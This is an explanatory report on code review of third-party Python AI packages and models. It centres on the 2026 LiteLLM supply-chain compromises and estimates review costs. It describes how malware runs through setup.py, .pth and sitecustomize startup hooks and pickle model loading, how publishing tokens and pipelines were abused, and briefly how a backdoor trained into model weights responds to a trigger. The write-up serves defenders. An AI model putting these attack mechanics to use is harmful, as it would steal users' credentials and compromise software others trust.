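# Code review of third-party AI libraries and models for malicious code: practice, coverage and cost

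## What reviewers look for and where code runs in an AI system

Code review of third-party AI libraries and models is the practice of reading software that strangers wrote, before running it, to check whether someone planted harmful code in it. The part that does the harm, which security researchers call the payload, typically copies passwords and cloud keys to an attacker or uses the victim's machine to mine cryptocurrency. A reviewer may read a package line by line or check what an automated tool has flagged. Both methods depend on how code gets into an AI project and when it runs.

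### How other people's code gets in

Most AI developers work in Python. A project lists the packages it uses, which are called its direct dependencies. An installer, usually pip, downloads them from a public package registry, which for Python is PyPI, the Python Package Index. These packages have dependencies of their own, and the installer downloads those too, although nobody on the project chose them. These are called transitive dependencies, and all the packages together make up the project's dependency tree.

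Anyone can publish on PyPI. People create about 700 to 800 new projects there every day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in 2026. Staff and volunteers remove the malware they find, but they do not vouch for the rest. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) tells users that they are responsible for reviewing a package before installing it.

A package can come as a source archive, which holds the source code as the author wrote it, or as a wheel, which holds exactly the files that the installer will copy onto the machine. For a package in pure Python, the two look much alike. But many AI libraries also have parts in C, C++ or Rust, and their wheels contain machine code for those parts without the source, as the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* explains. Such a package often needs a separate wheel for each operating system and type of processor. A single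 version of a library may therefore be a dozen different archives, and reviewing one does not cover the others.

Developers get models from repositories such as Hugging Face, a site where people share trained models. A single line of code can download a model and load it. The files contain mainly weights, the numbers that training produced, but they can also contain code.

### When the code runs

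A package's code can first run during installation. To install a source archive, pip must first build a wheel from it, which means running build code that the package's author supplied. In older packages this code is in setup.py, an ordinary Python program that runs with all the user's permissions. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* describes a test in which researchers added code to the setup.py of certifi, a common package of security certificates, and installed the result. The added code ran, and pip's output looked normal. Newer packages name a build tool in a configuration file, and pip runs that tool in a separate environment, but the tool can still read the user's files. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* cites a 2026 count by Christopher Ariza, who still found a setup.py in 454 of the 1,000 top packages on PyPI.

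Installing a wheel runs none of the package's code, and pip has an option to reject source archives. Without that option, a single transitive dependency available only as a source archive is enough for package code to run during installation.

Code can also run every time Python starts. At startup, Python reads all files ending in .pth in the directory where it keeps installed packages. These files are meant to list extra directories, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import", even if the program never uses the package (Python documentation, *site* page). A file that exploits this is called a startup hook. One of the two malicious LiteLLM releases in 2026 contained a startup hook. A package can also run code at startup through two specially named modules, sitecustomize and usercustomize.

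Python's developers have begun to phase out the execution of import lines in .pth files. Python 3.15, which came out in October 2026, still executes these lines, but versions from 3.18 on will ignore them. Python 3.15 also introduces .start files, which name a function for Python to call at startup, and an attacker can ship one of those just as easily. Warsaw (2026) acknowledges this in *PEP 829*, the proposal behind the change, so the handbook overstates the change when it describes it as closing the route. The benefit is to reviewers, who can now tell from the file names where startup code is and can read a named function instead of a line of crammed code.

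Code also runs at import, when a program loads a package by name and Python runs the package's \_\_init\_\_.py file. In April 2026, two malicious releases of Lightning, a framework for training models, used this file to start a background thread. The thread ran the payload while the import finished as usual, so the user had no reason to notice.

Loading a model can run code because many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle is in effect a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. It stores a function by name, without its code, and on loading, Python imports the module that contains the function and fetches it from there, as the Python documentation's *pickle* page describes. The instructions can then have Python call that function with arguments from the file, because some objects need a function call to rebuild them. By default, Python does not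 restrict which function the file can name. An attacker can therefore name os.system, which passes a command to the operating system, and supply any command as the argument. The command runs while the model loads. The text of a command does nothing unless the file also has Python call a function that runs it. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* prints an example that only saves a destructive command as a string, and loading that file would just give the string back. Some models also come with their own Python files, which the user's machine runs to load them.

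Last, planted code may wait until someone uses a particular function. In December 2024 an attacker got code into Ultralytics, a package for recognising objects in images with the YOLO family of models. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, traced the first two bad versions. The attacker had put the code in the function that runs when a program creates a YOLO model. It checked the operating system, downloaded a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero, started it and deleted the downloaded file. A test that only installed and imported the package would have found nothing wrong. (The attacker's two later versions ran on import.)

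### Malware and accidental vulnerabilities

Malicious code is put there deliberately to do harm, while an accidental vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker could exploit later. Both can involve the same functions. When the security company Trail of Bits reviewed a YOLO codebase, it reported twelve findings, five of them high severity. The findings included storing and loading models as pickle files throughout the code, and running system commands in a way that might let an outsider inject their own. Those flaws do no harm until someone supplies a malicious model or input, whereas the Ultralytics miner needed no further action from its author.

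Malware also needs a different remedy from a vulnerability. Astral, which makes the Python installer uv, points out that moving to a patched version is often enough to fix a vulnerability. Malware may already have stolen credentials by the time anyone notices it, so victims have to act at once and do more than remove the package.

Many projects run a tool that compares their packages and versions with a database of known vulnerabilities. A common one is pip-audit. PyPA's *pip-audit* documentation says that the tool "analyzes dependency trees, not code" and that users must not count on it to protect them from malicious packages. It can flag a bad release only after someone else has discovered the problem and a database has an entry for it. Running pip-audit on a list of packages that are not yet installed is also, for practical purposes, the same as installing them, so the check can itself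 run the build code of a malicious source archive.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) keeps a database of malware, separate from those of vulnerabilities. Its entries have identifiers beginning with MAL instead of CVE, as OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* explains. Astral's uv can optionally check packages against such entries before installing them. This is more useful against malware than pip-audit is, but it has the same delay, as Astral acknowledges. Lightning's maintainers disclosed their compromise on 30 April 2026, but the entry for it in the Python advisory database, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), dates from 29 June. A tool relying on that entry alone would have detected the attack only well over a month after the bad versions were quarantined on PyPI, when few people were still at risk.

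### Reading a package by hand

To catch malware that nobody has reported yet, someone has to look at the code. The first step is to fetch the exact archive that the installer would use, without running any of it. The Hacker News (2022) reported a finding by the security firm Checkmarx that the command "pip download" runs the setup.py of a source archive, just as installation does. Yet 0xv1n, in *setup.py Arbitrary Code Execution*, recommends this command for inspecting suspicious packages, with an option that forces pip to pick source archives, so a reader who follows the advice may run the malware they meant to examine. It is safer to download the file from PyPI's website, as zahlman advises in *Python packaging*, and open it with ordinary tools, since a wheel is a ZIP file and a source archive is a TAR file.

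The reviewer should also record the archive's hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. With hash checking on, pip rejects any archive whose hash is not on the project's list, so the installed archive is the one the reviewer read. Each wheel also contains a file called RECORD, which lists the wheel's files and their hashes. PyPI (2025) announced that it would reject new wheels whose contents do not match RECORD from February 2026. This check makes it harder to build an archive that different tools read differently. It does not help against planted code in general, because whoever builds a malicious wheel can write a correct RECORD for it.

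Reviewers next compare the package with the project's public source repository. A file in the package that is missing from the repository is called a phantom file, and it needs an explanation. It is even quicker to check whether the repository has a tagged version matching the release, and the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Vet a Python Package Before Installing It* puts this check first. According to the advisory that Corgea reproduces, the mining code in the first Ultralytics attack was in the files on PyPI but not in the public repository, so a comparison would have exposed it.

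Harmless packages also differ from their repositories, because building a package generates some files and leaves out others, such as tests. If an attacker has changed the repository as well, comparing it with the package won't reveal the malicious code, so reviewers also compare the new release with the last version they trust and read what changed. This usually leaves much less to read, but it depends on the earlier review having been sound. If a new package looks like a copy of a popular one under a similar name, adamcysec suggests in *Analyzing A Python Package* comparing it with the original.

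Reviewers first read the code that runs earliest. In a source archive, they start with setup.py and the build configuration. In a wheel, they look first for .pth and .start files and the two special startup modules, then read \_\_init\_\_.py. If the packages are already installed, the reviewer can start Python with -S, which skips the .pth and .start files and both startup modules.

Next, the reviewer searches the remaining code for anything that reaches outside the program: network connections, commands that start other processes, reads of files the package doesn't need, and access to environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. On Linux, one line of code in the third bad version of Ultralytics collected all the environment variables, encoded them and sent them to a web address, and a second line sent a list of the files in the current directory. Encoded text is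 also suspicious, especially when the program decodes a long string and then executes it, because a plain search for dangerous function names will miss any inside the encoded string.

None of these signs proves that code is malicious. A vision library has good reason to download files, and the Ultralytics attacker exploited that by adding a function called safe_run to the file that handled downloads, with a comment describing it as a safe way to run a file. A reviewer skimming the code might well have missed it. Reviewers need some knowledge of a package to judge whether it has any need to do what the code does. A vision library, for example, has no obvious need to fetch a program and run it in the background.

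Compiled parts are the hardest to review. The reviewer can rebuild them from source and compare the results, or reverse-engineer the machine code, but both are slow, so reviewers may be tempted to leave these files unread. Attackers know this, and the one who compromised xz-utils, a compression tool, hid the malicious code in a binary archive file. PyPI's staff cite that case in advising projects not to accept any binary files from contributors.

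### False alarms and missed malware

Reading code is slow, so most packages and models first go through a scanner, a program that flags suspicious items automatically. A scanner's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags as malicious, and its false negative rate is the share of malicious items it fails to flag. Triage is when a person checks the flagged items and decides which are malicious.

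The Ultralytics attack drew attention to a false positive. Users noticed that scanners on Hugging Face had marked several Ultralytics models as malicious. Schulz and colleagues examined the models and found that the scanners were flagging only getattr, a standard function for fetching a named part of an object, which the models used for an ordinary purpose.

Even a low false positive rate creates a lot of work when nearly all packages are harmless. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless packages would raise seven or eight false alarms a day on PyPI's 700 to 800 new daily projects, not counting updates to existing packages. False negatives are harder to measure because nobody has a full list of undetected malware.

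### What code review cannot find in a model

Reading code does not reveal the behaviour a model has learned. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* distinguishes code hidden in a model file from a back door trained into the weights. An image classifier with such a back door might work normally until a small pattern appears in the picture, and then always give the answer the attacker chose. The program that runs this classifier can be identical to the one that runs a clean classifier, because only the weights differ. A code reviewer can establish that loading the model will not steal passwords, but judging whether its answers can be trusted requires testing the model itself.

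## LiteLLM: two malicious releases in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package for using many companies' language models through one interface. Developers write requests in OpenAI's format, and the package translates them for more than 100 other models, according to LiteLLM. Some people use it as a library in their own programs, while others run it as a gateway, or proxy. A gateway is a server that forwards all of an organisation's requests to AI models, keeps logs and enforces budgets.

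To do this, the gateway needs the organisation's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and any other provider it uses. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) therefore describes it as the place where an AI system's most valuable keys are kept. Cloud credentials are often on the same machine, and the security company Trend Micro considers gateways valuable targets because they bring both kinds of credentials together.

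LiteLLM is also installed about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI. Many people who have it never chose it, because agent frameworks and similar tools install it as a transitive dependency.

In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) and October (1.107.0). The malware was not in LiteLLM's public source code either time.

### March: a stolen publishing token

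The March attack started with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known security flaws. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP took over a service account and released a malicious version of Trivy, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also inserted malicious code into 75 of the 76 version tags of the Trivy add-on for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its release pipeline, which automatically tests, packages and publishes the code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three reasons why running Trivy led to the loss of the publishing credentials. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so Trivy could reach things that only the publishing step needed. The PyPI credentials were stored there as environment variables and did not expire. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version,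 so the pipeline picked up the poisoned one. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, present this as their understanding at the time, three days after the attack.

The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They did not need to go through LiteLLM's pipeline or GitHub repository.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists where the malicious code was. In 1.82.7 it was in proxy_server.py, the module for the gateway. People who used LiteLLM purely as a library may never have loaded that module, and so may have escaped. Version 1.82.8 had a payload in the same module and also a startup hook, litellm_init.pth, which ran whenever Python started. (PyPI describes the malware as running on install. Strictly, the hook would first run the next time anything on the machine used Python, which could be seconds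 later.)

The payload collected environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords and cloud credentials, encrypted them, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud. LiteLLM does not own that domain, but a reviewer checking the code for suspicious domains could easily have mistaken it for the company's own.

### How a crash exposed the malware

Callum McMahon, who works at the company FutureSearch, was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor on 24 March. The plugin installed LiteLLM without McMahon asking for it, and soon afterwards the computer ran out of memory and stopped responding. According to *Anatomy of a supply chain attack*, a blog post by a LiteLLM user, McMahon traced the problem to the new package, decoded a payload hidden in it and published the first warning. The post also says that the FutureSearch team used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help find the cause.

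According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, the crash came from a bug in the malware that made it start new processes endlessly. This is an easy mistake to make with a startup hook. If the hook starts a second copy of Python, that copy runs the same hook and starts a third, and so on until the memory is full. Trend Micro thinks that with better code the attackers would have gone unnoticed and might still be stealing credentials. Someone would probably have noticed by now in such a popular package, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone found this malware by routinely reviewing the release.

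PyPI received 13 reports through a button for reporting malware, the first of them 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. It quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, which stopped further installations. LiteLLM says the quarantine came after about 40 minutes, but on PyPI's timeline nobody had reported the malware by then. PyPI's figure is the better one to use, because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM's own advice also covered a much longer period than 40 minutes. It told everyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they might be affected.

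The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI used this number to estimate how many installations were unpinned, meaning that they weren't held to a particular version and took the newest one. LiteLLM usually has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 260,000 over the time the malware was available. Downloads of the malicious versions were a little under half of that, so PyPI concluded that 40–50% of installations were unpinned. The estimate is rough because it compares a few hours on one day with a weekly average.

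The number of victims is less clear, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day, and the 119,000 downloads could come from far fewer organisations. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported the exposure as fact in its headline, but its summary says the releases "may have exposed" credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines.

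### What trusted publishing and signing prove

LiteLLM stopped releasing new versions while it rebuilt its pipeline, and published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, describes the new arrangement. Security scans and tests now ran in isolated environments, and publishing moved to a separate repository, so that a compromised scanner would have a harder time reaching the release credentials. LiteLLM also adopted two measures meant to show where a release came from: Trusted Publishing for its PyPI packages and signatures for its Docker images. (A Docker image is a bundle containing a program and everything it needs to run. Many organisations install the gateway this way.)

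With Trusted Publishing, a project tells PyPI which automated workflow, in which repository, may publish its package. PyPI gives this workflow a short-lived token when it runs, so the project no longer has to store a permanent token like the one the attackers stole in March. PyPI can also publish the package with an attestation, a signed statement of which workflow produced it.

Attestations could have helped people detect the malicious releases in March if LiteLLM had already been using them. The attackers uploaded their files from outside the pipeline, so the files would have lacked the usual attestation. PyPI expects such a release to attract more scrutiny, but a person or program has to check for the missing attestation.

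The signatures on Docker images work similarly. LiteLLM signed each image with a private key, using a tool called Cosign, and users could check the signature against a public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the image and that nobody has altered it since.

An attestation links a file to a workflow and a signature links it to a key, but neither shows that the code is harmless or that anyone has read it. If an attacker controls the workflow, the malware it produces has a valid attestation, and also a valid signature if the workflow does the signing. In March, Dholakia and Jaff listed three dangers they wanted signing to address: attackers publishing with stolen registry credentials, files altered in the registry, and version tags moved after a release. In all three, the attacker bypasses the official pipeline, whereas the October attacker used it.

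### October: malware from the official pipeline

LiteLLM published several accounts of the October attack while still investigating it, and later warned that parts of them were wrong. It now stands by the account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026).

The trouble began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system that ran AI coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for cancellation. But nobody cancelled the master key, which kept working for months.

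The agents on this system proposed changes to LiteLLM's code on GitHub, which required a token. The company had given them a token belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation, although it could have made them a separate account with few permissions. On 10 October the attacker logged in with the leaked master key and copied this token, which gave them control of every LiteLLM repository. Two-factor authentication did not prevent this, because GitHub treats a token of this kind as having already passed it.

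The attacker then added workflows to branches of LiteLLM's repositories that collected any passwords and tokens they could reach, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) also dates these workflows to 11 days before the release, so LiteLLM might have noticed them before then.

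To publish malware, the attacker had to change the separate repository that handled releases so that it would build LiteLLM from a malicious copy of the code. They first proposed the change in the normal way but failed to get it approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change.

Releases normally needed approval from an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to release more often, so that any engineer could approve a release started by another. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

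The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff found out shortly before 13:00, and PyPI's copies were frozen by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. Cornelißen notes that by then the malicious images were available under the version's own tag and under "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", which people use to get the newest image without naming a version.

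Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, took the PyPI release apart on the day of the attack. It consisted of seven wheels for different systems, and each installed the same three extra files:

- cook.pth, a startup hook of 12 bytes, whose only job was to import the next file
- cook.py, which stole credentials, including the provider keys in the gateway's database
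- sitecustomize.py, which Python also loads at startup, and which started a background program that repeated the theft every hour and ran new code from the attacker's server

The first files would be harmless on future versions of Python that ignore import lines in .pth files, but the third would still work because it doesn't rely on those lines. Microsoft's *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) also identifies startup hooks, credential theft and remote code loading.

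The three files that Singh found were ordinary Python, although LiteLLM's first announcement mentioned "compiled malware", which would have been harder for reviewers to check. LiteLLM's wheels do contain compiled code, because the company has been rewriting parts of the package in Rust. The attacker had compressed and encoded the contents of cook.py, so a reader could not see at a glance what it did, but the encoding was itself a warning sign.

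### Why the March hardening failed

The March changes made it harder for a compromised tool in the pipeline to steal a publishing token, which was how the first attackers had got in. The October attacker did not need a token, because they could make the pipeline publish for them. Under Trusted Publishing, PyPI accepts releases from a GitHub workflow, and whoever controls the GitHub organisation controls that workflow.

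Wang's later account suggests that LiteLLM's controls were much less independent than the company claimed on the day of the attack, when it wrote that the attacker had been forced to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The separate release repository did stop the attacker at first, but anyone with the owner's token could turn off its protections. The relaxed approval rule made the last step easier, but Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the same token to relax or remove the rule. Wang suspects that they used the engineers' tokens instead to leave fewer conspicuous entries in the logs. The owner's token, which was stored in an experimental system outside the release pipeline, was therefore enough on its own to get past all the pipeline's controls.

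LiteLLM responded by blocking new releases and removing everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure was safe. It began to revoke all its tokens, assuming the attacker had copied them. On 23 October it replaced the key that signed its Docker images. From 15 November, it replaced stored signing keys with keyless signing, in which the workflow gets a short-lived certificate for each release and users check which workflow the certificate names.

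This removes a key that someone could steal, but it would probably not have stopped the October attack. Under the instructions for checking version 1.114.0-dev.1, which Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, users confirm that the signature came from the release workflow on the main branch of the project-releaser repository. The attacker altered that repository in October. If another attacker took control of it and ran the same workflow, the malicious image would pass this check. Preventing this requires limits on who can change the repository and start a release.

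Two of LiteLLM's other changes address accidental vulnerabilities rather than malicious code. In November the company opened a private registry where customers can get fixes for the worst vulnerabilities before the public does, and Trail of Bits finished a review of LiteLLM's code. The company also announced changes to how often it releases and a trial of versions with long-term support. These may matter more for malware, because pressure to release often led the company to relax the approval rule.

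### Which checks could have caught the malware

The table shows how five common checks would have fared. It assumes that someone made the check before installing the package.

| Check | March (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) | October (1.107.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the GitHub repository | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Comparing the wheel with the repository | Finds the malware | Finds the malware |
| Reviewing changes from the last version's wheel | Finds the malware | Finds the malware |
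| Verifying signatures or attestations | Not yet in use; a missing attestation would have been a warning | Passes the malware |
| Staying pinned to an older version | Avoids the malware | Avoids the malware |

Reading the repository would not have revealed the malicious code in either release. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main branch in March, and in October Singh found no public commit with the added folder or the line that included it. A reviewer could have read all of LiteLLM's source on GitHub and still installed malware from PyPI. The review would have been useful to people who then built the package from the code they had read. In March, LiteLLM confirmed that those who had installed from GitHub were safe.

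**Comparing the wheel with the repository** works much better, but it has to cover file contents as well as names. The startup hook in 1.82.8 was a phantom file, present only in the wheel, so comparing file names would have exposed it. The payload in 1.82.7 was in a file that also belonged in the repository, so finding it would have required comparing the contents.

The three files added in October were also phantom files, and the wheel's RECORD listed them. The source archive on PyPI, however, left out the folder containing the malware. A reviewer who read that archive and then installed the wheel would have seen only one sign of the malware, an added line in a configuration file, `data = "cook"`, which made the build tool copy the folder into the wheel.

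A quick check for a release tag in the repository would have been falsely reassuring, because there was a v1.107.0 tag. Singh found that the code under this tag was labelled version 1.108.0. The published source matched a later commit, except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also occurred in LiteLLM's genuine releases. A tool that flagged every difference would therefore have flagged the genuine releases too, and users might have learned to ignore it by October.

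Comparing files cannot show whether the compiled Rust code in a wheel was built from the public Rust source, so the comparison would have been far less useful if the attacker had hidden the payload in the compiled code.

Even so, the method is practical. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 of its earlier PyPI releases and 20 Docker images with the matching commits, and listed them all as clean within three days. Users could have checked a new release the same way, but few people do this before installing one.

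**Reviewing the changes since the last version** would also have worked if the reviewer had compared the published wheels, not the versions on GitHub. Comparing 1.82.6 with 1.82.7 would have shown the payload as new lines in the gateway module. In October, the best comparison was with 1.107.0rc2, a clean test version of the same release. The three startup files would have shown up as new.

The malware is hard to find among so many other changes. LiteLLM publishes a new minor version about every week and, according to the titles of its monthly updates, fixed 583 bugs in September and 426 in October. A reviewer who read every change in order could take a long time to reach the malware. Checking first for new startup files would have revealed it almost at once in 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, but not in 1.82.7, which had none.

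**Verifying signatures** could have exposed the malware in March, if LiteLLM had already used attestations and users had insisted on them. It would not have exposed the malware in October, because the company's own pipeline built, signed and published it. A user who checked the signature on the Docker image would have found it valid, since the image did come from LiteLLM's pipeline.

**Pinning versions** means telling the installer to use one particular version of a package until someone changes the instruction. It does not detect malware, but it protected many people from both attacks because they did not receive the new version. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected in March for this reason. In October the official images were themselves malicious, and they reached users who had asked for "latest" but not those who had named an older version.

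Pinning is reliable only if it covers the entire dependency tree. McMahon had not asked for LiteLLM, so pinning only directly requested packages would not have helped. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, including transitive dependencies. It warns that the popular command "pip freeze" does not produce a lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

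The same applies to the tools in a build pipeline. The March attackers got in because LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy. For tools from GitHub, even a version tag is not a safe pin, because someone with enough access can move the tag to different code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's. PyPI advises using a commit hash instead, because nobody can make it point to different code.

Users who pin a version still have to update eventually, and a pin doesn't show whether the new version is safe. Waiting a few days before updating would have been enough in both attacks, because PyPI withdrew the malicious versions within hours. Installers can enforce such a wait, called a dependency cooldown. But a developer who updated to 1.107.0 during the 1 hour 45 minutes it was available would have written the malicious wheel's hash into the lock file. From then on, pip would have checked every download against that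 hash and accepted the malicious wheel because it matched.

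## Reading every line: what it costs for one AI project

Suppose a team decided to read all the third-party code in its AI project, once in full and again whenever something changed. LiteLLM is a convenient example for estimating the cost because its dependency lists are public. The estimate is rough because only some of the inputs come from measurements.

### How many packages and how many lines

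BerriAI, the company that makes LiteLLM, lists 50 direct dependencies for version 1.82.6, the last one before the March attack. Everyone who installs LiteLLM needs 12 of them. The other 38 are optional, and 25 of those are for people who run the gateway.

The official gateway image uses a longer list, LiteLLM's requirements file for the gateway, which names 72 packages. These include some transitive dependencies that the company added to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, but the file leaves out many others. For example, it includes aiohttp, a library for network requests, but omits at least seven packages that aiohttp needs. The lock file for Anthropic's Python library, on Debian's *uv.lock* page, lists those seven as aiohttp's dependencies.

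The true total is therefore higher than 72, but how much higher is unclear. In October 2026 ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed 255 dependencies from a single file in LiteLLM's repository, without naming the file. If it was the lock file, the count probably includes tools that only LiteLLM's developers use, so 255 may be too high for the gateway.

Debian, a Linux distribution, publishes source line counts for its packages. Version 3.13.3 of aiohttp, which LiteLLM uses, has 62,860 lines of Python and 20,773 of C. Version 0.75.0 of Anthropic's library, which is newer than the version LiteLLM uses, has 29,737 lines of Python. These counts overstate the amount of code most users install because they cover the whole source package. Debian's folder listing for aiohttp, for instance, includes tests, examples and documentation tools.

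Two packages are a very small sample. The estimate assumes an average of 30,000 lines per package, about the size of the smaller of the two, because LiteLLM's list contains many small utilities. The list also contains some very large packages, so the real average could easily be half or twice that.

### How fast people can read code

Software engineers have studied code inspection, the systematic reading of a program to find errors, since the 1970s. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) draws on this research to advise people who check spreadsheets, and derives a rate of about 100 to 200 lines an hour from the usual rules. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives a slower rate, summarizing the guidelines for reading documents in general as about one 300-word page an hour.

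In practice, people often read faster. In *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013), inspectors read about 630 lines an hour, including blank lines and comments. Their checklists directed them to certain parts of the code, so they read the rest more quickly.

### The estimate

The first review takes

total lines ÷ lines read per hour.

After that, the yearly upkeep is the sum, over all packages, of

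releases per year × changed lines per release ÷ lines read per hour.

The number of changed lines is another assumption. Debian's count for aiohttp 3.13.1 is 62,038 lines of Python, so the package grew by 822 lines over the next two releases, or 411 lines each. The number of changed lines must be at least this high, because rewriting a line does not make the package longer. The full set of assumptions is:

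- 72 packages with an average of 30,000 lines, or 2.16 million lines in total
- 12 releases per package per year, with 500 changed lines each, or 432,000 changed lines a year in total
- one reader for each line, at 150 lines an hour
- 1,600 hours of reading in a staff-year
- a cost of $100 an hour, including overheads

With these assumptions, the first review takes 14,400 hours, a year's work for nine people, and costs $1.44 million. Upkeep then takes 2,880 hours a year, the work of nearly two full-time staff. The table shows the results at half and twice the reading rate, and at the 630 lines an hour from the 2013 study.

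| Lines per hour | First review, 72 packages | Yearly upkeep, 72 packages | First review, 255 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 18 staff-years, $2.9 million | 3.6 staff-years, $576,000 | 64 staff-years, $10.2 million |
| 150 | 9 staff-years, $1.4 million | 1.8 staff-years, $288,000 | 32 staff-years, $5.1 million |
| 300 | 4.5 staff-years, $720,000 | 0.9 staff-years, $144,000 | 16 staff-years, $2.6 million |
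| 630 | 2.1 staff-years, $343,000 | 0.4 staff-years, $69,000 | 7.6 staff-years, $1.2 million |

Some of these assumptions are probably too optimistic. Hardly anyone can read code attentively for eight hours a day, and the 2007 paper gives two hours as the usual limit for one inspection. Reading for four hours a day instead of eight would double all the staff-years in the table.

The allowance for upkeep may also be too low. It assumes 6,000 changed lines per package per year, but aiohttp grew by almost 11,000 lines of Python between version 3.11.16 (51,898 lines by Debian's count) and version 3.13.3. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code than they used to, and that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line of code.

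The estimate leaves out LiteLLM's own code, which its developers presumably know. A company that installs LiteLLM would have to read that code as well, and it changes quickly. *litellm 1.110.4* (BerriAI, 2026) lists 33 final releases between 4 and 25 November 2026. Many of these are fixes to older versions that BerriAI maintains in parallel, so no user needs them all. Even so, a user who stayed on version 1.108 would have had 18 releases to read in three weeks.

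### How many flaws reviewers find

A team could work all these hours and still miss the malware. Experiments with planted flaws give some idea of how likely this is, although those flaws looked like accidental mistakes and were not malicious code.

In the online study *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly professional developers, to review a 160-line change to a Java program. The change had two security flaws: it wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method. Of the 33 people in the control group, who received no special instructions, only one (3%) found the first flaw and seven (21%) found the second.

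Another group of 41 had the same task but were told that the researchers were interested in security. Of these, 19 (46%) found the password leak and 25 (61%) found the use of MD5. Two further groups also received security checklists, one written for this change, but did not do significantly better. Mentioning security helped a lot. Several people in the control group explained that they had been concentrating on other things, such as readability.

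In an earlier experiment, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 2021) asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines that contained one of two flaws. One was SQL injection, a textbook mistake that lets an outsider slip commands into a database query, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found it. The other was an exploitable failure to reject negative numbers, and only 14 of 66 (21%) found it. The researchers then told everyone who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and let them look again. Twenty of them found it, but 60 still did not.

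Planted malware may be easier or harder to find than these flaws. A new startup file that decodes a long string and runs it looks suspicious to anyone who knows about startup hooks. But an attacker can disguise the code, and a reviewer of real packages might read hundreds of thousands of harmless lines before reaching it.

Reading faster saves less than the table suggests. The 2007 paper cites a 1991 study by Russell in which inspectors reading 150 lines an hour found errors in 3.7% of lines, while those reading 750 lines an hour found errors in only 0.8%, about a fifth as many. The faster inspectors may have had simpler code with fewer errors to find, but *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), another paper on spreadsheets, cites two more studies in which faster reading was associated with finding fewer errors. If this also holds for malware, a team that doubles its reading rate to halve the cost may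 also roughly halve its chance of finding the payload.

A second reader would be more likely to catch malware that the first missed, but would double the work of the first review to 18 staff-years. If each reader had a 50% chance of spotting the malware, and those chances were independent, together they would have a 75% chance. The real figure would be lower, because code that fools one person is more likely to fool another. *Sarbanes-Oxley* estimates that even several rounds of inspection find only about 90% of errors.

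### Code that nobody can read as source

The formula counts lines, but an installed package may contain machine code, which has no lines to count. LiteLLM's list includes nodejs-wheel-binaries, a package that delivers a compiled copy of Node.js. The package aiohttp is mostly Python but also has compiled parts. The lock file on Debian's site lists 17 wheels of aiohttp 3.12.13 for Python 3.10 and another 17 for Python 3.11.

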